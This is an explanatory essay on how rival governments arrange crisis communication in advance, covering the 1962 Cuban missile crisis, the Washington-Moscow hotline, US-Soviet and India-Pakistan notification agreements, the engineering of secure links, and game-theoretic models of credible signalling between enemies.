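# Crisis communication and scenario planning agreed in advance between rivals

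## Why rivals agree in advance how to talk in a crisis

Rival governments sometimes agree, before any crisis, how they will contact each other, what they will disclose and what each will do if something sudden and ambiguous happens. The best-known such arrangement is the hotline, a direct link between two governments or militaries for urgent messages, which may carry text, voice or video. Nuclear powers also notify each other of missile tests, and officials and scholars from hostile countries meet privately to work through hypothetical crises. The first of these arrangements dealt with nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm.

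The practice took its modern form after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American spy planes had found the Soviet Union building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island and demanded that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. For the next six days the two men tried to settle the crisis with no direct way to talk to each other.

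### How messages travelled in October 1962

On Friday 26 October, a messenger brought the US embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev, who hinted that the Soviet military presence in Cuba would become unnecessary if Kennedy promised not to invade. It arrived at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated it and cabled it home in sections. According to the notes in the State Department's official document collection, *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the first section reached Washington at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m., more than eleven hours after the letter reached the embassy. In *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (American Heritage, 2002), Khrushchev's son Sergei blamed the delay on technical trouble at Moscow's central telegraph office.

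By Saturday morning Khrushchev wanted different terms. In Sergei's telling, the Friday draft had also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy, but Khrushchev struck that out after hearing a rumour, which began with an American newspaper reporter, that an invasion of Cuba was two days away. Overnight his embassy in Washington reported that the invasion was off for now, and he decided he had asked for too little. He knew the telegraph was slow, so he had a new letter, which again asked for the removal of the missiles from Turkey, read out on Moscow radio in the hope that it would overtake the first. Kennedy's advisers already had the first letter when the broadcast went out at 5 p.m. in Moscow, 10 a.m. in Washington, just as they were sitting down to discuss the crisis.

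Kennedy read the new text aloud as it came into the room. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records some of the guesses about the reason for it. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought the Soviets might be stalling. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wondered whether hard-liners had published their own demands to sink Khrushchev's private offer. Kennedy suspected a stream of proposals meant to shield the continuing work on the missile sites. Khrushchev's son Sergei, recalling the events forty years later, attributed the difference between the letters mostly to a rumour and its correction. If he is right, all three guesses were wrong. Kennedy also complained that, now the radio broadcast had made the Turkish demand public, he had lost the chance to raise it privately with the Turks.

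Other messages took odder routes. On the Friday, John Scali, a correspondent for ABC television, had lunch with the KGB's station chief in Washington, Feklisov, who went by the name Fomin. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested much the same deal as Khrushchev's letter. Americans long assumed that the Kremlin had sent Feklisov, but according to the Cold War International History Project, he insisted at a 1989 conference in Moscow that the proposal had come from Scali. On Saturday, with a Soviet tanker about 600 miles out, an American official pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, to tell them. At the same meeting, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed stopping the tanker by force if it would not stop when asked.

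Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis largely through the press. On Saturday evening, Kennedy sent his reply by cable, by hand to the Soviet embassy and to reporters, all at once (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*). On Sunday, the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, cabled his ambassador in Washington that a favourable reply would follow by radio (Gromyko, 1962). Kennedy answered that broadcast before he received the official text.

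### A stray plane and a hunted submarine

Two incidents on the same Saturday arguably came closer to starting a war than the muddle over the letters did. In the first, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska, and Soviet fighters took off to meet it. Kennedy heard of this at his four o'clock meeting and decided to keep it quiet unless the Soviets made it public. The next day Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asked how he should interpret such a flight at such a moment, when an intruding plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". Kennedy (1962) replied with an explanation he could have sent a day earlier. He wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that the plane was unarmed,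 that it had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests and that the pilot had made a navigational error.

The second incident is more instructive because Washington did send a warning. The US Navy was hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba and wanted a way to tell them to surface. In *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*, Rusk (1962) had the American embassy tell the Soviet government that American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" and that a submarine hearing them should surface on an easterly course. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, an official correctly assures Kennedy that the message has gone to Moscow. But according to another National Security Archive posting, the submarine commanders said in interviews decades later that they never received it.

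One of those submarines, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October it surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft, which lit it with searchlights, fired cannon around it and dropped charges. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. This version rests on other officers' later accounts, and the National Security Archive (2022) cautions that none of them witnessed the exchange between the two men. In his only known public talk about that night, Arkhipov avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo. It is therefore uncertain how near Savitsky came to firing, though it seems much safer to believe that he had no idea what the explosions meant.

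After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments both wanted a direct line. Steven Miller explains in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) that leaders on both sides now feared a war that neither wanted and had seen how badly ordinary diplomatic channels served them. Negotiators from the two countries had been discussing safeguards against surprise attack since 1954, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, and a White House planning paper written during the crisis listed direct links between the two national command centres among the things worth negotiating. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement the following June.

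A hotline would have carried Khrushchev's Friday letter in a fraction of the time, and Kennedy could have used it to explain the stray U-2 at once. It would not have helped the submarine B-59, because the American warning had reached Moscow but gone no further. Speed might even have been a disadvantage. According to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Kennedy replied to the Friday letter, ignored the Saturday one, and had his brother Robert tell the Soviet ambassador in private that the missiles in Turkey would soon be leaving anyway. Two leaders on an open line would have found it harder to pretend that one of the letters did not exist. Miller notes more generally that ambiguity sometimes leaves a leader room to back down without humiliation.

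### The general problem

When one side sees an event that could be an accident or the start of an attack, it has minutes or hours to react. The right reaction depends on what the other side intends, which nobody can observe. The other side, if it knows about the event at all, has to guess how its rival is reading it. If it expects a violent response, it has reason to ready its own forces, and those preparations then look like proof of the attack the rival feared. Each side knows that the other is guessing, which makes waiting feel more dangerous. Even if neither side is aggressive or stupid, the result can be inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows more violent although neither side meant it to.

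Rivals can also misread events that are not military. Sergei Khrushchev writes in American Heritage that the Soviet leaders, meeting on Sunday 28 October, heard that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock and assumed he would announce an invasion. In fact, American stations were planning to repeat his speech from the previous Monday. The mistake hurried the Soviets towards a settlement, but it could as easily have hurried them towards escalation.

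American officials warned in their paper proposing the hotline that, in a crisis, "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". An explanation that arrives in time can correct the assessment. One reason to arrange communication beforehand is that cables, translators and codes take months to set up. Another is that any proposal for new rules during a confrontation looks like a trick or a sign of weakness, and each side will judge it by who gains immediately. In calmer times neither side knows whose missile will go astray, so both can accept the same rule.

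### Five parts of an arrangement

Any arrangement for crisis communication between rivals has five parts: a channel, a trigger, the content of the message, an agreed response and rehearsal. An invented case shows what each part does. Norland and Suria are hostile, nuclear-armed neighbours. During maintenance at a Norland base, a technician accidentally launches a missile with no warhead. It is heading for Suria and will land in seven minutes.

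Norland's duty officer first needs a channel to someone in Suria who is awake, speaks a shared language, can tell that the call is genuine and can quickly reach the people who control Suria's missiles. The American submarine signals failed at that last step, between the foreign ministry and the commander at sea.

The next part of the agreement is the trigger, an event or threshold that both sides agree calls for a message or a response. Norland and Suria might have defined it as any launch that nobody ordered and that may cross the border. Without such a clause, the officer has to ask permission to tell an enemy about an embarrassing mistake, and the government will want to discuss it. Kennedy's first instinct about the stray U-2 was to say nothing in public and wait. A trigger lets governments decide before a crisis whether to communicate, but it works only if the wording covers what actually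 happens. If Norland and Suria had written "test launches", the officer would have had to work out whether the clause applied while the missile was in flight.

The two sides can also settle the content of the message in advance, down to a form with blanks for the time and place of launch, the heading, the expected point of impact, whether there is a warhead, and whether any other missile is being prepared. A form is quick to fill in and hard to misread in translation. Suria can check some of the entries against its own radar, such as the heading and that there is only one missile. It has to take the absence of a warhead on trust, and everything else in the message depends on that entry. A notification is a message that one side has agreed to send when a listed event, the trigger, happens or is planned.

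An agreed response is what each side has said in advance it will do, or not do, after a trigger. Suria might promise to keep its forces at their existing level of readiness until the missile lands. Norland might promise to lock its other launchers and let Suria's inspectors examine the wreckage. This is the hardest part to sign, because a government must agree to hold back when it may really be under attack. The American submarine procedure included a response, surfacing on an easterly course, but Washington had announced the procedure without Soviet agreement to any of it.

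Finally, the two countries have to practise. The cheapest way is a tabletop exercise, a discussion where participants play roles and decide what to do as a written scenario unfolds. Norland might learn from one that its duty officer has no authority to release the form, or that the two sides give times in different time zones. Participants also learn how the other side thinks, which a form can't capture. They might find, for instance, that Suria's generals would treat a sudden silence on the line as a worse sign than the missile.

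Real arrangements seldom have all five parts. A hotline alone is just a channel, and each side still has to decide when to use it and what to send. But diplomats count hotlines as confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually short of arms limits, that make a rival's conduct easier to understand and predict. Just building one shows each side that the other takes the danger of an accident seriously.

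### Who does the talking

Diplomats classify such conversations by who takes part. Track one is talks between officials, who can commit their governments and so speak carefully. Track two involves only private experts, such as academics, retired officers and former ministers. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials often attending in a personal capacity. The unofficial tracks matter most for discussing scenarios. A serving general who speculates aloud about how his own country might lose control of a missile risks having the other side take it for policy or a confession, whereas a retired general can speculate, even wrongly, without speaking for his government.

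Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House rule, named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs. Participants may use what they hear but, to protect speakers, may not reveal who said it, what organisation that person belongs to or who else was present. Outsiders may therefore learn that someone proposed a notification for stray missiles, but be unable to tell whether the idea came from a deputy chief of staff or a visiting lecturer.

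### Why it is hard to know whether any of this works

Much of the record is secret, and what governments choose to release may flatter them. Nobody can rerun the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with a hotline, or a later crisis without one, so when a crisis ends peacefully the channel may have helped, done nothing or made matters slightly worse. Governments also don't set up hotlines at random. Of the hotlines that Miller lists, all but the one between Greece and Turkey include at least one nuclear-armed state, and many join countries that have fought or nearly fought each other. A simple count would therefore find hotlines where there are crises, even if the hotlines did not cause them. The bias can also run the other way, if rivals tend to sign such agreements when relations are already improving. The remaining evidence is partial. Treaty texts record what governments promised, and researchers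 can use theory to work out when a message between enemies deserves belief. Declassified messages and memoirs cover a few crises closely. Statistical studies and experiments allow comparisons that single histories cannot, but their conditions differ from those of a real emergency. Participants in private talks report on how useful they were, and have an obvious temptation to overstate it. The rarest evidence, and perhaps the most telling, comes from rivals who rehearsed for a shock and then suffered one.

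## What the agreements require each side to tell the other

Treaty texts are the easiest part of the record to obtain, and they show how much two hostile governments were prepared to tell each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their agreements between 1963 and 1989. The first set up a channel but set almost no rules for its use. Later ones specify which events require notice, the deadline and the facts to send, and one also lays down what soldiers and pilots must do after a mishap. India and Pakistan have similar agreements, but their notices contain less information.

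### From an open line to listed events

The hotline *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), in the Aerospace Corporation's copy, is mostly about equipment. It gives the cable's route (Washington, London, Copenhagen, Stockholm, Helsinki, Moscow), the number of teleprinters each side must hand over, and each side's share of the rent for the cable between London and Helsinki. On how the link would be used, the governments agreed only that it was for "time of emergency" and that each would promptly deliver incoming messages to its own leader. The vagueness was deliberate. In the working paper that proposed the link, American officials had argued that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable.

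The first list of events requiring notification came in 1971, out of talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches and joint action if a third country attacked, whereas the Americans wanted notifications. The Accidents Measures Agreement closely followed the American list. Each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear detonation, unexplained missile incidents and interference with missile warning systems. Each must also announce a planned missile launch, but only if the missile will fly beyond that side's territory towards the other.

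The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. Soviet warships had taken to shouldering American ones aside and shining lights at their bridges, and American crews did similar things. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The two navies later negotiated the agreement themselves, in under seven months. It bans certain dangerous manoeuvres, supplies special signals for ships and sets a yearly review meeting. It also requires notices to airmen and mariners three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. These public notices warn people to keep out of an area for a stated time but need not give the reason, so a Soviet analyst reading one before an American missile test could only guess that the hazard was a missile.

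In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a centre in each capital to handle these notices. Four years earlier, two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres with a broader role, which would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss doctrine and forces. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres and that the Soviets insisted on keeping them to nuclear matters. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres transmit an agreed list of notifications, and either side may add others as a gesture of good will. The State Department's commentary rules out any crisis management role for the centres, and leaders in a crisis would still use the hotline.

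Two agreements soon gave the centres more notices to send. In 1982 President Reagan had proposed notice of every long-range missile launch, and negotiators had worked the idea into the draft of a much larger arms treaty, START. In May 1988 the two sides took it out of the draft and signed it as a separate agreement within weeks. An agreement of September 1989 requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving its strategic forces and heavy bombers, however many it holds, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*.

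The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), published by the United Nations, comes closest to the full five-part arrangement because it contains agreed responses. It covers four kinds of peacetime incident: straying into the other side's territory, using a laser dangerously, hampering the other's forces in a zone both have marked for special caution, and interfering with military command networks. A pilot who strays must keep trying to make contact on the radio frequencies listed in the annex. The other side must give instructions and whatever help it can. The pilot must then leave or go where directed. On landing, the pilot may contact a defence attaché or consul, while the hosts look after the crew and protect the aircraft. This procedure would have suited the case of the American U-2 over Chukotka in 1962.

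Some duties are stricter than others, however. Soldiers who receive a complaint about a laser must investigate and switch it off if it could do harm. A force whose command network suffers interference only "may" report it, perhaps because a report would reveal that the interference was working. The agreement also preserves each side's right of self-defence, so it never obliges a government to hold fire when it believes it is under attack.

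### One launch notice, field by field

The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) applies to intercontinental missiles and to missiles fired from submarines. If the US Navy plans to test a missile from a submarine in the Atlantic on 10 March, for example, the Washington centre must notify the Moscow centre at least 24 hours ahead, and the notice must include three entries.

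The first entry is the date, 10 March. The notice is valid for four days starting on that date, so the Navy can launch at any time from 10 to 13 March without sending another message. It also does not have to tell Moscow if it postpones the launch within those four days or cancels it.

The notice also gives the launch area, which for a launch from land is the area of the launch site. Because a submarine's safety depends on concealment, the agreement lets the Navy give only a named sea or bay, or a quadrant of the ocean, defined as a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of the ocean's area. A radar crew can still connect a launch with the notice, but the area is far too large for anyone to find the submarine from it.

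The last entry gives the map coordinates of the impact area. The Navy decides how large the area is, and can either list its corners or give the centre and radius of a circle. This is probably the most useful entry, because Russian radar can check whether the missile is heading for the declared patch of water or for somewhere else, such as Murmansk.

The notice does not have to give the type of missile, what it carries or why the Navy is testing it, and Moscow does not have to reply.

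### What India and Pakistan tell each other

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Each air force has to know where the installations are to keep that promise, so the agreement requires each government to give the other the installations' latitude and longitude every 1 January and whenever there is a change (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). The installations include power and research reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and large stores of radioactive material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the agreement does not require details of what goes on inside them.

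The two governments first exchanged lists in 1992 and have continued to do so since. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls this the only instrument between them that they have unfailingly carried out, though it says only that each side hands over the coordinates of "at least a set" of its facilities. A government could leave a secret plant off its list, but then the other side's pilots would not know to avoid it.

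In 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to give each other advance notice of military exercises, manoeuvres and troop movements, and on the same day they signed a pact on preventing violations of each other's airspace. Tension had risen in 1986 and 1987, when the Indian army put more than 500,000 troops in the field for an exercise called Brasstacks, and large manoeuvres had raised it again over Kashmir in 1990.

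The October 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* between India and Pakistan, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to give at least three days' notice of a five-day window for any test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The annexed form is two sentences long. It has blanks for the governments' names and the dates but gives no coordinates, only a fixed statement that the launch site, impact area and flight path comply with the agreement's distance limits.

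A government that receives the form can use public warnings to work out where the missile will go. The testing country must issue these warnings to aircraft and ships, and they mark the danger area without specifying the danger. Together, the Indian form and the public warnings give Pakistan most of the information in an American launch notice. Test missiles must also stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, and must come down at least 75 kilometres away. A missile that crosses either therefore cannot be a test that followed the rules.

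The agreement has large gaps. It leaves out surface-to-air missiles and cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can manoeuvre. A Pakistani diplomat told Arms Control Today in 2005 that the limits reflected "mutual reservations", and India tested two surface-to-air missiles on the day of the signing. The agreement also did not cover the type of Indian cruise missile that landed in Pakistan by accident in 2022. Alberque and colleagues point out that one window may include several launches, which a nervous neighbour could take as cover for a surprise attack. They add that China, which Indian planners also worry about, sends India no launch notices.

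A 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that could cause radioactive fallout or nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *India, Pak sign `transperancy treaty`* (2007). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in 2017 that the two sides had extended the agreement to 2022. They had also agreed on a foreign ministry hotline for nuclear incidents, but Walker and Facini (2022), in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, write that experts assume it is obsolete or out of use. If so, the two governments no longer have the channel best suited to the agreement with the tightest deadline.

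| Agreement | Trigger | Required content | Deadline | Channel | Reply owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, undefined | None | None | Teleprinter link between governments | No |
| US–Soviet accidents measures, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear or missile incident; interference with warning systems; launch towards the other side | The incident or the planned launch | Immediately; for launches, in advance | Hotline for urgent messages; since 1988, the centres for launches | No |
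| US–Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Activity that endangers ships or aircraft | Area and time, without the nature of the hazard | Three to five days before | Public notices to airmen and mariners | No |
| US–Soviet missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Date, launch area, impact area | 24 hours before | The centres | No |
| US–Soviet strategic exercises, 1989 | One major exercise a year with heavy bombers | When the exercise begins | 14 days before | The centres | No |
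| US–Soviet dangerous military activities, 1989 | Straying over a border, harmful laser use, obstruction, interference with command networks | The problem, in set phrases or signals if necessary | As it happens; for lasers, before use if possible | Local radio; defence attachés | An action in some cases: guide the stray crew, switch off the laser |
| India–Pakistan nuclear facilities, 1988 | The new year, or a change | Latitude and longitude | 1 January | None named | No, but each side sends its own list |
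| India–Pakistan missile tests, 2005 | Test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | Five-day window; statement that the test obeys the distance limits | Three days before the window | Foreign ministries and high commissions | No |
| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents, 2007 | Accident that could cause fallout or nuclear war | Information about the accident | Immediately | Foreign ministry hotline, status doubtful | No |

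### Why so little is enough

The duties in the table, except those concerning stray pilots and lasers, are to inform the other side. Hardly any of the required information concerns what a weapon can do, what it would be aimed at in a war, or why something went wrong. Even the 1989 agreement on dangerous activities requires only "appropriate information" about incidents, and each side judges what is appropriate.

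These omissions made the agreements possible to sign. A missile launch is hard to hide from a rival with good radar, so announcing it a day early reveals almost nothing and avoids alarming the rival. Disclosing the missile's accuracy, however, would help the rival in a war. Requiring officers to explain an accident before reporting it would delay the report, because they would wait for an investigation. The Indian and Pakistani lists are close to the limit of what a country can safely tell a rival, since the rival could use a list of places not to bomb to choose targets. Both sides presumably tolerate this risk because they exchange the same kind of list on the same day, and because large reactors are difficult to hide anyway.

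Washington and Moscow tried to go further. START, which they signed in 1991, required each side to name the missile type and give the other access to telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts about its speed, steering and stages. Those rules lapsed in December 2009. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early warning data. A companion memorandum would have extended launch notices to missiles that fly more than 500 kilometres and to space rockets, with a second notice after each launch. Neither the centre nor the wider notices went into operation. Negotiators could not agree on funding, liability and tax, and Russia would not go ahead with the wider notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe.

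Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and intrusive ones fail. The history fits, but the sample is small, and the quarrel over missile defence might have caused even a modest scheme to fail in those years. The telemetry exchange is also a partial exception. Rivals disclosed capabilities in some detail when this was part of a treaty that limited both sides' weapons, but they have not kept such disclosure going after the treaty ended.

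### Engineering a link that both sides will trust

The hotline between Washington and Moscow has always carried text, by teleprinter from 1963, by fax from 1986 and by a form of email since 2008. Text gives both sides the same record, lets a leader consult advisers before answering, and keeps tone of voice and interpreters' slips out of the exchange. It is also slower than speech and worse at conveying mood, which may at times be a drawback. Fax also let leaders send maps and charts, which a telephone could not, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) notes.

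The 1989 agreement on dangerous activities gives pilots and ships' captains voice radio because they need speed more than a record. Crews use a table of set phrases if they share no language, and visual signals if the radio fails. Walker and Facini write that another voice link, the telephone line between the Indian and Pakistani military headquarters, was long unreliable and "noisy", although later reports describe an upgrade to optical fibre.

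On the 1963 link, Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian. Each side receives the other's exact words and has its own translators translate them. The risk centres work the same way. Watch officers in Washington handle six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, because they now also exchange messages with many other governments and international bodies.

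Each side has to know that a message is genuine. In 1963 the two governments exchanged coding tapes through their embassies, so that neither had to reveal ciphers it used elsewhere. The centres' original machines combined each fax with random data from floppy disks, which were also exchanged through the embassies.

According to the U.S. State Department text, each government may staff its centre as it sees fit. The Americans put theirs in the State Department and the Soviets put theirs in the Ministry of Defence. One clear advantage of the Russian choice is that the radar operators work for the same ministry. When Norway told Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket in 1995, the notice never reached the radar operators. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres' great merit is that their messages are in effect "preauthorized", so a watch officer can fill in an agreed format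 and send it without first getting a minister's approval.

The officers test the line every two hours. The 1987 agreement also gives them an "orderwire", a typed side channel where operators can coordinate before and during a transmission. This lets an operator in Moscow confirm that a page has arrived without committing the Russian government to any view of it. If a reply were required, the watch officer would need instructions before answering, and a late answer, or none, might look like a hostile signal.

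It is less certain that any of this equipment would survive a war. The designers relied on spare routes. A radio circuit through Tangier backed up the 1963 cable, and by the 1980s the hotline ran over two satellite circuits and one wire circuit. But Miller quotes a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Leaders might therefore lose the link when they needed it to stop a nuclear war.

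CATALINK is intended for that situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) describes it as an initiative for a secure and resilient link that many countries would develop together. Existing hotlines mostly join two capitals at a time, so a crisis among three or four nuclear powers would require several of them to work at once. A shared system would avoid that, but each government would have to trust equipment that its rivals had also worked on. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest inviting outside experts, such as CATALINK's, to brief the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty on upgrading their links. CATALINK remains a proposal, and nobody can fully test its resilience except in the disaster it is meant for.

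### The traffic, and what outlived New START

The American and Soviet centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. By far the largest traffic since then came from New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under it. The director of the American centre, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov yearly counts for 2017 to 2022, which add up to 12,892 New START notices, or about six a day. The United States sent 7,669 of them and Russia 5,223. The same counts include one message each way, every year, under a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.

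Russia sent 891 New START notices in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, up from 677 the year before. Such counts show that the notification system works and that staff on both sides use it daily. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, and Zhukov accept that the counts do not show that the risk of war has fallen.

Most of the messages stopped in 2023. Russia suspended New START in February, and the United States kept sending its own notices until June in the hope that Moscow would resume. Later that year, Time reported that Russia sent only occasional notices of ballistic missile launches, although it still staffed its centre and operators kept up their routine contact.

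The launch agreement of 1988 and the exercise agreement of 1989 have no end date, and a government that wants to leave must give twelve months' written notice, so the expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 did not end them. The State Department had written in an April 2025 compliance report, quoted by Alberque and colleagues, that both "remain in force independent of New START". Russia's foreign ministry said in 2023 that it was still sending launch notices. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides have continued to comply since the treaty expired, because neither has accused the other of stopping. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because governments do not always publish such complaints.

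Outsiders can rarely check whether governments comply, because the messages between the centres and the Indian and Pakistani test notices are all confidential by agreement. In interviews between 2022 and 2025, Indian and Pakistani officials complained to Alberque and his colleagues that the other side had failed to announce some missile tests. Those tests were planned, so each government had days to prepare a two-sentence form. Complying with the accident agreements of 1971 and 2007 would be much harder, and the treaty texts can't show whether governments would do it. A government must tell its enemy at once that something has gone wrong with a nuclear weapon, while its own officials are still finding out what happened and may fear that the enemy will take advantage.

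## What theory says a message between enemies can achieve

A government that has just launched an attack has strong reason to call it an accident, so its rival can't simply believe a notice sent under an agreement. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied when enemies should believe each other's messages. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real crisis and can't show that a hotline prevented a war, but they do show what a message needs to change a suspicious reader's mind.

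### The burglar and the false alarm

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two sides into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. The example also appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

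Schelling found that such suspicions do not feed on each other between two calculating players, although it seems obvious that they should. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking a rival that is waiting is worth 0.5, being attacked while waiting is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below 50%, each side can see that the other has no good reason to strike, and fear of the other's fear adds no reason to attack. If either side's chance of a mad or mistaken attack is above 50%, war is certain.

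The spiral returns if each player becomes more likely to attack as the danger seems to grow, as a nervous man with a gun does. Schelling's military equivalent is a warning system whose operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that thinks an attack has become more probable will sensibly demand less evidence before it retaliates. This raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so its rival lowers its own standard of evidence too. The process may settle at a somewhat higher level of danger, or the danger may keep growing. A message could stop it, but only by changing one side's estimate of what the other is doing.

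### Why a rival's word is worth little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars are costly, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are arguing over something worth $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better. But if both are certain that they would win, each expects $80 from war and no split will satisfy them both. Fearon asked why governments don't clear up their disagreement about who would win by sharing what they know about their forces and their willingness to fight.

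Fearon's answer is that each side also wants a good deal. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to win concessions, or hide its strength because revealing it would spoil a surprise attack or help the enemy prepare. In his model, one state decides how much territory to seize after hearing the other announce what it would fight for. If fierce announcements made the first state take less, every opponent would make one, whatever it really meant to do. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Such a message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so a liar could send it too.

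Fearon points to July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A costly signal is an act or message that a rival believes because a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that a leader would suffer for breaking. Slantchev (2004) points out that a government has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, and that mobilisation also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. Costly signals can also make war more likely, because the ones that best distinguish determined rivals from bluffers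 often carry a real risk of war.

Most of that list is useless to a government trying to explain an accident. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* distinguishes threats, which convince an adversary that a state will fight if challenged, from assurances that it will not attack if left alone. Mobilising troops works well as a threat but very badly as an assurance. To reassure a rival, a government needs to do something that would hurt its chances if it were planning to attack, such as keeping its bombers on the ground where the rival can count them.

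Cheap talk can sometimes be credible, however. Fearon allows that a government may protect its reputation if it expects to meet the same rival often enough in similar disputes, and Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits Sartori with a fuller account of how a bargaining reputation makes threats believable. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, adds that besides giving in or fighting, a threatened state can find new allies, arm itself or strike first, so a government that makes an idle threat may suffer for it later. Reputation should help with routine notices, because an office that has sent thousands of accurate ones has a reputation to lose. It probably matters much less when a government is about to start a nuclear war, because that government has little reason to care whether anyone believes its next launch notice.

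### How free talk could avert an arms race

Talk that costs nothing can achieve more when each side mainly wants to match what the other does. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that must decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side built it, but would rather build it than be the only side without it. Each knows its own cost of building, which may include political and moral costs, but not its rival's. The two costs are independent. A few governments have costs so low that they will build regardless of what the rival does.

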